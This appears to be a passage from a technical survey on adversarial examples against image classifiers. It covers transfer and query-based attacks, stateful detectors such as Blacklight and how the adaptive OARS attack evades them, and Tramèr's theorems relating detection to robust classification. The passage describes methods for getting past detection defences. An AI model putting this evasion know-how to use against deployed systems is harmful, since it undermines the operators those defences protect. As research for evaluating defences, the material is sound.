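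In a transfer test, the attacker trains a substitute on separate data, attacks it, and submits the resulting images to the real system. Carlini and Wagner split the training images in half and trained one network on each half, both with the extra "adversarial" class of Grosse and colleagues. They attacked the first network and submitted the results to the second. The attack succeeded 98% of the time, with an average L2 change of 5.3 (pixel values range from 0 to 1). Without the extra class, the success rate was the same and the average change was 5.1.

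The white-box attacks on MNIST needed changes of 2.26 and 2.05. If the transfer test also used MNIST, as seems likely from the distances, secrecy more than doubled the change an attacker needed. But the detector added only 4%, and nearly all of the increase came from hiding the classifier, which an operator can do without a detector.

Carlini and Wagner tested the detector of Metzen and colleagues against an attacker who knew the classifier but not the detector. Examples made to evade one copy of the detector also evaded a second copy 84% of the time. Making the examples more confident raised this to 98%, but required a 28% larger change, which was still invisible. They report these figures for MNIST, which is odd because they evaluate this detector on CIFAR-10 everywhere else and remark that it relies on a type of network rarely used for MNIST.

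The dropout detector, which had been the hardest to fool, did little better. On MNIST, attacks transferred to it 90% of the time with a change of 3.68 and 98% of the time with a change of 4.23. Secrecy didn't help the detector that measures how typical an image's activations are. An attacker with 5% of the training data, none of it overlapping with the defender's, didn't have to change images more than a white-box attacker did.

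These attackers still had the right type of detector, the right training method and data from the same collection. An attacker who guessed wrong about any of these would presumably do worse, but the tests don't show by how much.

### Attacks by query

An attacker who can submit images and see the answers doesn't need a substitute. If the service returns probabilities, the attacker can estimate the gradient. The NES attack sends n noisy copies of the current image and computes

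gradient ≈ (1/σn) Σ L(x + σuᵢ) uᵢ

Here uᵢ is a random noise pattern, σ is its strength and L is the loss. Patterns that raise the loss get more weight, so the average points roughly in the direction that raises it. The Square attack tries random square patches and keeps those that help, without estimating a gradient.

Other attacks need only the predicted label. The Boundary attack starts from an image that already has a wrong label and moves it towards the original picture in small steps that keep the label wrong. HopSkipJumpAttack (HSJA) does this faster by also estimating a gradient near the decision boundary.

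The number of queries an attack needs varies widely. In the trials of *AdvQDet* (2024), with a perturbation budget of 0.05 on pixel values from 0 to 1, Square needed an average of 17 queries on CIFAR-10 and 108 on ImageNet. HSJA needed an average of 265 on CIFAR-10 and about 80,000 on ImageNet.

A detector that judges one image at a time doesn't, in principle, block a query-based attack, because the attacker can use rejections as feedback too. Stateful detectors try to detect the attacker's search by storing past queries and raising an alarm when a new one is too similar to earlier ones, whether or not any of the images is adversarial.

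*Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019), by Steven Chen, Carlini and Wagner, introduced stateful detection. Their detector compares each query with earlier ones from the same account and bans the account after an alarm. Ordinary attacks still succeeded at a high rate, but they set off at least 200 alarms on average, so an attacker would have needed about 200 accounts. But in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023), Feng, Hooda and colleagues needed only 2 to 21 accounts on CIFAR-10, depending on the attack.

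### Blacklight

Li, Shan and colleagues (2020), in *Blacklight*, compared each query with those from all accounts, which makes extra accounts useless. Storing and comparing whole images would be too slow, so Blacklight reduces each one to a short fingerprint:

1. Round the pixel values (0 to 255) coarsely, in steps of 50.
2. Write the image out as one long row of values and take every run of 20 consecutive values, or 50 for ImageNet. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,053 such runs.
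3. Turn each run into a number with a one-way hash function and a secret random value. Without the secret, nobody can work out which runs will produce which numbers.
4. Keep the 50 highest numbers as the fingerprint.
5. Reject the query if it shares more than 25 of them with any stored fingerprint.

If the rounding groups are 0 to 49, 50 to 99, and so on, raising a value from 120 to 125 changes nothing, while raising it from 148 to 153 changes the 20 runs that contain it. An attack that moves ten scattered values into new groups changes about 200 of the 3,053 runs and leaves about 47 of the 50 numbers the same.

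Li and colleagues tested Blacklight against five attacks on four image collections, mostly with a perturbation budget of 0.05. Blacklight detected every attack, usually within 2 to 7 queries, although it needed 19 to 48 to detect the slower Boundary attack. When it rejected the queries it flagged, no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries. It flagged fewer than 0.1% of clean test images.

Blacklight's developers tried to evade it by adding noise to the queries, rotating them or taking larger steps, but it still detected every attack that reached an adversarial image. Blacklight clears its stored query fingerprints daily, so an attacker could also wait for the next clearing after each rejection, but the fastest attack would then have taken about three years.

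### OARS

Feng and colleagues then built an adaptive attack, OARS (oracle-guided adaptive rejection sampling), which adjusts its queries in response to the detector's rejections. The attacker doesn't need to know which stateful detector is running, or whether there is one. This weakens the secrecy argument, because the attacker can learn the missing information from the detector's behaviour.

Six existing attacks never succeeded against Blacklight in their ordinary form. When strengthened with OARS, they succeeded between 81% and 99% of the time on CIFAR-10 and between 38% and 100% on ImageNet.

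The added cost was small. On CIFAR-10, NES needed about 1,540 queries instead of 900, which would add less than a dollar at typical commercial prices. The largest added cost, for HSJA on ImageNet, was about $18.

Feng and colleagues made Blacklight stricter by loosening its definition of "similar", which raised the false positive rate from 0.2% to 0.9% on about a million small images. Each of the six attacks still succeeded more than 63% of the time.

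*AdvQDet* replaces the fingerprint with a neural network trained to give altered copies of a picture nearly the same representation. In its own trials, all six OARS attacks failed every time, and detection took about three queries on average. But none of the three performance measures counts false alarms, so the trials don't show how often the detector would wrongly flag ordinary users. According to the paper, the method also can't stop transfer attacks, which need no queries to the real system.

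### A detector that also looks for drift

Harmless queries can also be similar, as when a fixed camera sends almost the same picture all day. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) proposed using features of the whole sequence of queries, and *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Fang and Chang, June 2026) used the sequence to reduce false alarms.

The first phase of Lee and colleagues' method groups similar queries, much as Blacklight does but with coarser and partly random rounding. The second phase examines any group of at least 15 queries. It tracks the probability the classifier gives to the first image's label across the group, and uses the Ljung–Box test to check whether each value depends on earlier ones. The probability tends to drift during an attack because each query is based on the previous answers. Lee and colleagues expect no such pattern in images from a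 camera, though a car driving slowly towards the camera might well produce it.

They tested 100 sequences of each of four kinds: attacks, unrelated pictures, noisy copies of one picture, and successive camera stills. On both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, their detector flagged all the attacks and nothing else. With its default settings, Blacklight also flagged all the attacks, but it flagged at least 96 of the camera sequences and 76 of the noisy ones too. No false alarms in 300 sequences is a good result, although the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 1%.

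In another test, Lee and colleagues hid the first 50 queries of an attack among 7,000 clean images, 2,000 of them camera stills. They report average true positive rates of 1.00 on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and false positive rates of 0.00 on CIFAR-10 and 0.06 on ImageNet. The 0.06 is hard to interpret because they define the true positive rate as the share of flagged queries that were attacks, and the false positive rate as the share that were clean. The two rates should therefore add up to 1, but on ImageNet they add up to 1.06.

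If 0.06 is the share of clean images flagged, the detector would reject about 420 of the 7,000, which is far too many. If 0.06 is instead the share of alarms that were false, and each stream contained one attack, the detector flagged only about three clean images.

Detection took about 20 queries on CIFAR-10 and 45 on ImageNet. That is early enough to stop HSJA, but Square needed an average of only 17 queries on CIFAR-10 in the *AdvQDet* trials, so it could often finish before being detected.

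### Do evasive attacks need heavy noise?

Lee and colleagues also ran OARS against their detector, using HSJA and the Boundary attack on 20 images from each collection. Neither attack succeeded within 50,000 queries. They argue that OARS succeeds only by adding so much noise that the noise defeats the purpose of an adversarial example, and that any other adaptive attack on their detector would have the same problem.

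Their results for Blacklight give some reason to doubt the test. Three groups have now run these two attacks against it:

| OARS attack on Blacklight | Feng and colleagues | *AdvQDet* | Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| HSJA, CIFAR-10 | 82% | 100% | 0% |
| Boundary, CIFAR-10 | 98% | 100% | 0% |
| HSJA, ImageNet | 50% | 93% | 35% |
| Boundary, ImageNet | 38% | 37% | 55% |

Chance can't explain a fall from 82% or more to none out of 20. The classifiers and settings differed, but the most likely explanation is that the 2026 version of the attack was weak on CIFAR-10. If so, its failure against the new detector on the same images is also only weak evidence that the detector is robust.

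The test also covered only the first phase. The complete detector raises an alarm only if the second phase confirms the first phase's result, so it is more lenient than the version OARS failed to beat.

The argument about noise is flawed because an attacker can learn from noisy queries and still end with a clean-looking image. Feng and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the final image was within the distortion budget of 0.05, and OARS often met that condition against Blacklight. Lee and colleagues themselves describe another attack that evades Blacklight with only a small distortion.

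Even the noise in the queries was not especially heavy. The heaviest that OARS selected against the new detector was uniform between −20 and 20, evidently on a scale of 0 to 255, which gives a root-mean-square size of 11.5. Feng and colleagues allowed the same attacks an L2 budget equivalent to about 12.75 on that scale, if their "normalised" distance is also a root mean square.

There is still something to the argument. Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, analysed a toy detector that rounds every pixel value and flags a query only if all the rounded values match an earlier one. The detection rate is then at most

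1 − p(1 − false positive rate), where p = 1 − (2Φ(0.5/β) − 1)^d

Here β is the standard deviation of the noise, measured in rounding steps, d is the number of pixel values and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. p is the chance that the noise moves at least one value from the middle of its rounding group into another. (The published formula uses the chance that every value moves, which gives a much weaker bound.)

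For a CIFAR-10 image, with d = 3,072 and almost no false positives, the detection rate can be at most 99.8% with noise of 0.1 steps and about 7% with noise of 0.15 steps. Real detectors tolerate some mismatches, so they should keep working at higher noise levels, but Hooda and colleagues found the same trend in Blacklight.

They also found that noisier queries gave the attacker a worse estimate of the gradient, so each step raised the loss by less. A detector that forces enough noise into the queries could therefore make an attack impractically slow.

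### Evidence from deployed systems

The secrecy argument also assumes that real attackers rarely go to this much trouble. Most of the evidence for this comes from outside image classification. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) reports that Apruzzese and co-workers from industry and universities could not identify a real attacker who computes gradients. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats the point for network intrusion and adds that outsiders normally can't query intrusion detection systems.

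An attacker can search for adversarial changes without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) points out that someone could make random changes and keep the best ones, which is roughly what the Square attack does with images.

There is little evidence about real attacks on image systems. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020), which draws on evaluations of deployed systems, found it unclear how the usual assumption of small changes applies to real vision systems, and noted that attackers have other methods. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed allegedly real attacks, mainly from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. One of its categories is attacks by academics without malicious intent, some of them on production systems. The malicious attackers in NIST's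 phishing case didn't use gradients.

A search of published accounts found no image service known to run one of these detectors, no recorded malicious attack on such a detector, and no measurement of the harm caused by false alarms. Companies have reasons not to disclose any of these, so this is only weak evidence that they don't exist.

The missing false alarm figures matter most to an operator deciding whether to install a detector. Rates from research collections are a poor substitute. Blacklight, for example, flagged 0.2% of a million assorted pictures but nearly every sequence from a fixed camera. The harm from a false alarm also depends on how the service responds. *AdvQDet* suggests that a service could answer a suspicious query with the stored answer to the earlier, similar one. An attacker would learn nothing new, and the owner of a fixed camera would usually still get the right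 label.

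## Proofs relating detection to robust classification

Tramèr proved that one can turn a detector that withstands every change of a given size into a classifier that withstands every change of half that size. Researchers can therefore check a surprising claim about detection against the best results for robust classifiers, which they have tested for longer and more strictly.

### From a detector to a classifier

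Tramèr treats the classifier and its detector as one function f, which returns either a label or a rejection, written ⊥. For a clean image x with correct label y, he defines three error rates:

- The risk is the share of clean images for which f(x) ≠ y, rejections included.
- The robust risk at distance ε is for classifiers that can't reject. It is the share of clean images for which some input within ε of x gets a label other than y.
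- The robust risk with detection at distance ε is one minus the robust accuracy with detection. An image counts towards it if f(x) ≠ y, or if f returns anything other than y or ⊥ for some input within ε of x.

Suppose f has risk α, and robust risk with detection β at distance ε. The theorem states that there is a classifier g, which never rejects, with risk at most α and with robust risk at most β at distance ε/2. Given an input x̂, which an attacker may have changed, g works as follows:

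1. Run f on x̂. If f returns a label, return that label.
2. If f rejects x̂, search for an input x′ within ε/2 of x̂ that f accepts, and return the label f gives to x′.
3. If there is no such input, return a random label.

For example, suppose an image is a single number. Clean images of class A are at 0, clean images of class B are at 5, and an attacker can move an image by at most ε = 4. The detector accepts anything within 0.5 of 0 as A and anything within 0.5 of 5 as B, and rejects everything else. The attacker can't get a clean A accepted as B, because it can be moved only as far as 4 and the B zone starts at 4.5.

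Now the attacker moves an A to 2. The detector rejects it, so g searches from 0 to 4. The only accepted inputs in that range lie between 0 and 0.5, and g correctly answers A. If the attacker moves the A to 3 instead, g searches from 1 to 5, finds only accepted inputs labelled B and wrongly answers B. The detector still catches that change, but g is only guaranteed to withstand changes of up to 2.

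The proof checks each way that g could go wrong on some x̂ within ε/2 of a clean image x. If the wrong label came from step 1, then f itself accepted x̂ with a wrong label. If it came from step 2, then f accepted x′ with a wrong label, and the triangle inequality gives

d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε

so x′ is a successful attack on the detector within its own budget. If g reached step 3, then f rejects everything within ε/2 of x̂. That includes x, and rejecting a clean image is an error. So whenever g fails on an image, f fails on it too, and the robust risk of g is at most β. On clean images g repeats every label that f gives, so its risk is at most α.

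The factor of two is unavoidable. If the clean A is at 0 and the clean B is at 4.1, a detector that accepts only those two exact values withstands every change of up to 4. But any classifier must label the midpoint, 2.05, as either A or B, so it can't withstand changes of 2.05 to both images.

Step 2 makes g too slow to run. An image has thousands of pixel values, and no known method can search every combination within ε/2 in a reasonable time for a deep network. A defender could still try a quick, incomplete search by gradient descent. If that search returned a wrong label for an image changed by no more than ε/2, the defender would have found an adaptive attack that beats the detector.

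### Codes that detect or correct errors

Tramèr's construction copies a standard method for decoding messages. Suppose a sender transmits 000 for "no" and 111 for "yes", and noise flips some of the bits. The receiver can detect up to two flips, since it takes three to turn one valid message into the other, but can correct only one by choosing the nearest valid message. If two flips turn 000 into 011, the receiver can tell that something is wrong but would wrongly correct the message to 111.

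In the theorem, clean images correspond to valid messages and the attacker's change corresponds to noise. The main difference is that engineers choose valid messages to be far apart, but they don't control how far a picture of a cat is from the nearest picture of a dog.

### From a classifier to a detector

The converse theorem shows that a classifier with robust risk β at distance ε/2 can be converted into a detector whose risk, and robust risk with detection at distance ε, are both at most β. This is the boundary-probing detector mentioned earlier, which rejects x̂ if the classifier gives any input within ε/2 of x̂ a different label. In the example above, a classifier that divides A from B at 2.5 becomes a detector that rejects everything between 0.5 and 4.5.

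Suppose the detector accepts some x̂ within ε of x and gives it a wrong label. Everything within ε/2 of x̂ must then have the same wrong label. That includes the point halfway between x̂ and x, which is also within ε/2 of x, so the classifier wasn't robust on x.

Tramèr states this for any distance measure, but the proof works only if the halfway point exists. If pixels are restricted to whole numbers from 0 to 255 and the budget is 1, half the budget allows no change, and the theorem would imply that every accurate classifier can be turned into a robust detector. The problem hardly matters for budgets of several steps.

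Unlike the first direction, this one lowers accuracy on clean images to the classifier's accuracy under attack, because the new detector rejects every clean image within ε/2 of a boundary between classes. In April 2026, the best CIFAR-10 classifier on the public ranking RobustBench labelled 93.68% of clean images correctly, and 73.71% under the strongest known attacks at an L-infinity budget of 8/255 (pixels from 0 to 1). Applying the converse theorem would turn it into a detector for a budget of 16/255, but that detector would reject about 20% of clean images that the classifier had labelled correctly.

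### Would a slow classifier be surprising?

Tramèr argues that the theorem is informative even though nobody can run the classifier it produces, because it gives explicit instructions for building that classifier from a claimed detector, with no additional training data. Proving only that a robust classifier exists would add little, since people easily recognise objects in slightly altered pictures and such classifiers presumably exist anyway. He compares two hypothetical claims about CIFAR-10. Defence A is a classifier with 90% robust accuracy at 4/255, and defence B is a detector with 90% robust accuracy with detection at 8/255. Most researchers would have doubted A, because the record without extra data was about 79%. The theorem gives them equal reason to doubt B, unless unlimited computation is a way to get robustness.

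Tramèr doubts that it is, for two main reasons. Other researchers had proved that in one artificial task a robust classifier needs more data, however much computing is available. And on CIFAR-10, adversarial training can already reach 100% robust accuracy on the training images, so the difficulty is carrying that robustness over to new images. He says himself that this is a judgement about current methods, and the theorem doesn't prove it.

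Later results count slightly against him. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the best 2021 entry that RobustBench lists as using no extra data reached 66.10%, compared with 73.71% now. The newer network trained on 300 million synthetic images, which RobustBench doesn't count as extra data, so more computing does seem to have produced some robustness. But that computing was used in training, while the classifier in the theorem does its extra work only after an image arrives. Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025), in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, cite a 2022 evaluation by Croce and others of defences that use extra computation on each input. Under adaptive attack, none of these defences improved on ordinary fixed ones.

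Gluch and colleagues also proved that computing after the input arrives can help a defender in principle. They used an artificial generative task in which each correct answer continues a long calculation by some steps. An attacker can feed a model's answers back to it as new questions until they require more calculation than it could have done in training, and encryption hides how far along each question is. This eventually defeats every fixed model within the training limit, but not a defender who keeps calculating after seeing the question. The proof relies on several cryptographic assumptions.

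For classification, Gluch and colleagues found a different pattern. If one side has enough of an advantage in computing (roughly the square of the other's resources), there is either an attack that fools every weaker defender, or a defence that either labels attacked inputs correctly or flags them. Their defence works partly by flagging inputs on which two models disagree. This makes sense for labels because two correct labels must be the same, but two different answers to a generative task can both be right. They also note that Tramèr's reduction doesn't apply in their setting, where attackers may submit any input and both sides have limited computing.

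### Fourteen published detectors

Tramèr applied the theorem to 14 detectors from the literature. Few of the papers reported robust accuracy with detection, so he mostly worked from the error rates they did report:

robust risk with detection ≤ false positive rate + false negative rate + classifier's clean error

The false negative rate is the share of attacked images that the detector misses. The sum counts some images twice, such as a clean image that the classifier mislabels and the detector rejects, so the real claim may be stronger. This check doesn't work for a paper that reports only an AUC.

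In 12 of the 14 cases, the result implied a slow classifier more robust than the best existing one Tramèr could find. The table shows nine of the detectors, including those of Miller, Lee, Roth, Jha and Yu and their co-workers, all from 2018 or 2019. Budgets are on a pixel scale of 0 to 1.

| Detector | Images | Budget ε | Robust accuracy with detection at ε | Best classifier at ε/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
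| Grosse and colleagues | MNIST | L-infinity, 0.5 | at least 98% | 94% |
| Yin and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | L2, 1.7 | at least 90% | 66% |
| Feinman and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | L2, 2.7 | at least 43% | 36% |
| Miller | CIFAR-10 | L2, 2.9 | at least 75% | 30% |
| Lee | CIFAR-10 | L-infinity, 20/255 | at least 81% | 59% |
| Roth | CIFAR-10 | L-infinity, 8/255 | at least 66% | 79% |
| Hendrycks and Gimpel | ImageNet | L-infinity, 10/255 | at least 76% | 30% |
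| Jha | ImageNet | L-infinity, 2/255 | at least 30% | 55% |
| Yu | ImageNet | L-infinity, 26/255 | at least 7% | 5% |

Tramèr works through the example of Miller's detector. A robust accuracy with detection of 75% at an L2 distance of 2.9 implies a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at half that distance, 1.45, where the best classifier of the time reached 30%. The 30% comes from attacking one published network, which may not have been trained for such large changes. It could therefore understate what was possible, but a gap of 45 points is hard to explain that way.

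Some of the gaps are smaller. Tramèr describes the implied classifiers as far beyond the state of the art, which overstates the gap for Yu's 7% against 5% and Feinman's 43% against 36%. The two exceptions, Roth's and Jha's results, implied nothing beyond existing classifiers. That makes them less surprising, but they could still be wrong.

The tests for the other 12 most likely missed attacks that would have worked. Most of the papers had tried only fixed attacks, and Tramèr treated their results as estimates of the worst case, though some may not have been intended that way. Adaptive tests could also produce implausible numbers. Raghuram and others reported that their detector caught at least 95% of adaptive attacks on MNIST at an L2 budget of 8.9, with up to 20% false positives. That budget is larger than the average distance from an MNIST digit to the nearest image of a different digit,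 so an attacker could often replace a 3 with a genuine image of an 8, which a detector would have no basis for rejecting.

Tramèr states the conclusion mildly in the published abstract, as "casting some doubts on the results' validity". Carlini and Wagner or Tramèr and colleagues had already confirmed such doubts about several of the detectors by attacking them.

Lee's claim still looks too good, even though classifiers have improved since. A classifier that withstands changes of 10/255 also withstands changes of 8/255, so Lee's result implies at least 81% robust accuracy at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, well above the current best of 73.71%. (One RobustBench entry scored 75.28% on AutoAttack, the standard set of attacks, but a stronger attack reduced it to 73.10%.) Miller's result can't be compared as directly, because RobustBench keeps no record at an L2 distance of 1.45. Narrow gaps such as Yu's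 may well have closed.

On ImageNet, Hendrycks and Gimpel's result implies a robust accuracy of at least 76% at a perturbation budget of 4/255. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) gives a range of 26% to 64% for the 30 robust classifiers that RobustBench lists at that budget. The 64% is only approximate, because Bunzel gives the same upper limit for CIFAR-10, where the best model scores over 75%, but the 12-point gap is probably too large to be explained by an error in that figure.

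### Systems with proved robustness

Some systems come with a proof, called a certificate, that no change within the budget can fool them on a given image. An undiscovered attack can't make their certified robustness an overestimate, so Tramèr compared a certified classifier by Zhang and others with a certified detector by Sheikholeslami and others. Both are for CIFAR-10, with L-infinity budgets on a pixel scale of 0 to 1.

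| Detector's budget | Certified detector | Classifier's budget | Certified classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 37% | 4/255 | 39% |
| 16/255 | 32% | 8/255 | 33% |

The detector performs almost exactly as well as the classifier does at half the budget, as the two theorems would suggest. Tramèr takes this as evidence that, with current techniques, rejecting inputs roughly doubles the budget a system can withstand.

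This support is fairly weak. There are only two comparisons, both between the same two methods. The detector adapts earlier techniques for certifying classifiers, and the two may have similar limits for that reason. As Tramèr points out, the theorems are also less informative here, because unlimited computing would certainly help with certificates. With it, one could certify any robust classifier by checking every point within the budget.

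A certified classifier can also serve as a practical version of the detector in the converse theorem. It accepts an image when it can prove that the label stays the same within ε/2, and rejects it otherwise, so it will reject some safe images that it cannot prove are safe. Accuracy is a bigger problem. One certified classifier on RobustBench has a proved robust accuracy of 32.24% at 8/255, close to its 32.64% accuracy under actual attacks, but it labels only 44.73% of clean images correctly.

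### What the steganalysis results would imply

The detectors of Liu and colleagues were not among the 14, and neither they nor Tramèr made the following calculation. In the trials of Liu and colleagues, enhanced SRM had a false positive rate of 1.22% and a false negative rate of 1.21% against IGSM with a budget of 8 (L-infinity, pixels from 0 to 255). If these held for every attack within the budget, the detector and classifier together would have a robust accuracy with detection of at least

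100% − 1.22% − 1.21% − clean error = 97.57% − clean error

Liu and colleagues don't report the clean error of their classifier, VGG-16. If it is 28%, which is about normal for this network on ImageNet, then by Tramèr's theorem there would be a slow classifier with about 70% robust accuracy at 4/255.

That would be higher than the roughly 64% that Bunzel gives as the top of today's range, and would stay higher for any clean error below about 33%. *VanillaBench* puts the average robust ImageNet classifier at 46.7%. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) lists RobustBench classifiers ranging from 38.8% to 53.6%, but its table leaves out some of the strongest.

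Whatever clean error is assumed, the implied classifier could lose at most about 2.4 points between clean and attacked images, the sum of the detector's two error rates. The average robust classifier in Bunzel's survey loses 26 points, from 73.1% to 46.7%, which makes the implied result look even stranger. VGG-16 had no special training against attacks, so nearly all of the implied classifier's robustness would have to come from counting patterns of neighbouring pixels.

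It's much more likely that an attack aimed at the detector would raise these error rates. Liu and colleagues tested only fixed attacks and never claimed otherwise, so the calculation doesn't contradict their experiment. But the calculation and the successful attack on the simpler SPAM features are both reasons to expect that a good adaptive attack on enhanced SRM would succeed.

### When rejecting an image has a cost

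Tramèr's definition lets a system reject any changed image without penalty, however small the change. In *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023; not the group behind PACA) objected that a useless system can score well under this definition. One detector they tested, CCAT, rejected only 1.82% of clean MNIST digits and had a robust accuracy with detection of 75.5% at an L-infinity budget of 0.4 (pixels from 0 to 1). Yet for 99.3% of the digits, a change of at most 0.02 was enough to get the image rejected. If a self-driving car's sign reader had the same weakness, an attacker could stop it from reading speed limits by making very small changes to the images.

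They therefore count a rejection as an error if the change is smaller than some share q of the budget. With q = 0 this is Tramèr's definition, and with q = 1 rejecting never helps. They then proved a more general version of the converse theorem, for classifiers with two classes. Take any classifier and reject every input within δε of its boundary, where δ is between 0 and 1. The error rate of the new system at budget ε is at most the ordinary robust risk of the classifier at distance

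ε′ = max{(q + δ)ε, (1 − δ)ε}

The best choice is δ = (1 − q)/2, which gives ε′ = (1 + q)ε/2. If rejecting a changed image is never penalized, the classifier has to withstand only changes up to half the budget, as in Tramèr's theorem. If rejection is unpenalized only for changes larger than half the budget, the classifier has to withstand changes up to three quarters of it. The bound is tight in the worst case, so no rejection rule can always do better.

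For example, suppose the budget is 8 steps out of 255 and every clean image is at least 6 steps from the boundary. The system rejects anything within 2 steps of the boundary. A change of less than 4 steps leaves the image more than 2 steps away on the correct side, so the system still labels it correctly. A change of 8 steps can push the image at most 2 steps past the boundary, where the system rejects it. Without rejection, changes between 6 and 8 steps could fool the classifier.

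The practical version of this defence starts from an adversarially trained network. It runs a short PGD attack on each incoming image and rejects the image if the label changes. On CIFAR-10 the attack had ten steps and an L-infinity radius of 0.0055 on pixels scaled from 0 to 1, or about 1.4/255. For a perturbation budget of 8/255, the converse theorem would require a radius of 4/255. Chen and colleagues kept the radius small so that the system would reject only about 5% of the clean images it had labelled correctly.

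They designed adaptive attacks against it and combined them with existing ones. At a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the better version had a robust accuracy with detection of 57.1%, compared with 50.0% when the same kind of network rejected images on which it had low confidence. At 16/255 the figures were 21.9% and 15.1%. Tramèr's theorem says that the 57.1% result at 8/255 implies the existence of a classifier with 57.1% robust accuracy at 4/255. The best classifiers had reached 79% at 4/255 by 2021, so the result is plausible. But 57.1% is well below the 73.71% that RobustBench's best classifier now reaches at 8/255 without rejecting any images.

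The defence made a much bigger difference on MNIST. The network had been trained against changes of up to 0.3, and the system rejected an image if a further change of up to 0.1 altered its label. In theory, a classifier that withstands changes of 0.3 should then be protected up to 0.4. Attacks with changes of up to 0.4 succeeded on every test digit when the network rejected images by confidence, but the consistency check cut the error rate to 9.6%. Rejection appears to be most useful against changes slightly larger than the classifier can withstand alone.

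### Limits of the theorems

Detection could still bring a real benefit if it is only "nearly as hard" as classification, as the title of Tramèr's paper puts it. On CIFAR-10 without extra data, the best classifiers of 2021 had about 79% robust accuracy at 4/255 but only about 66% at 8/255. If detection at 8/255 is as hard as classification at 4/255, rejecting images could have raised robust accuracy at 8/255 by up to 13 points, though with some loss of clean accuracy.

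The theorems also ignore running time. A fast detector may exist for which the matching classifier is hopelessly slow. Researchers have constructed artificial tasks in which learning a robust classifier is too hard for any practical computer, under standard cryptographic assumptions, and Tramèr's theorem doesn't imply that learning a detector is too hard there as well. Limits that apply even to slow classifiers do carry over. If no classifier can be both accurate and robust at distance ε, no detector can be at 2ε. (The paper has ε/2 here, but the theorem gives 2ε.)

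The theorems also don't cover adversarial patches, where the attacker can make any change within one connected region of the picture, as with a sticker on a road sign. The usual measure of such an attack, the number of pixels in the patch, violates the triangle inequality. If one small patch changes the top left corner of a picture and a second changes the bottom right, no single small patch can turn the original picture into the final one. The search in step 2 could therefore end at an image that the detector wasn't meant to handle.

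The theorems also don't cover attackers with partial knowledge. Robust accuracy with detection counts an image as a failure if any harmful change exists within the budget, whether or not anyone could find it. A detector could fail this test on every image and still stop most attackers who don't know its parameters. Transfer and query tests are needed to find out whether it does, because even a perfect detection rate against such attackers wouldn't imply a robust classifier.
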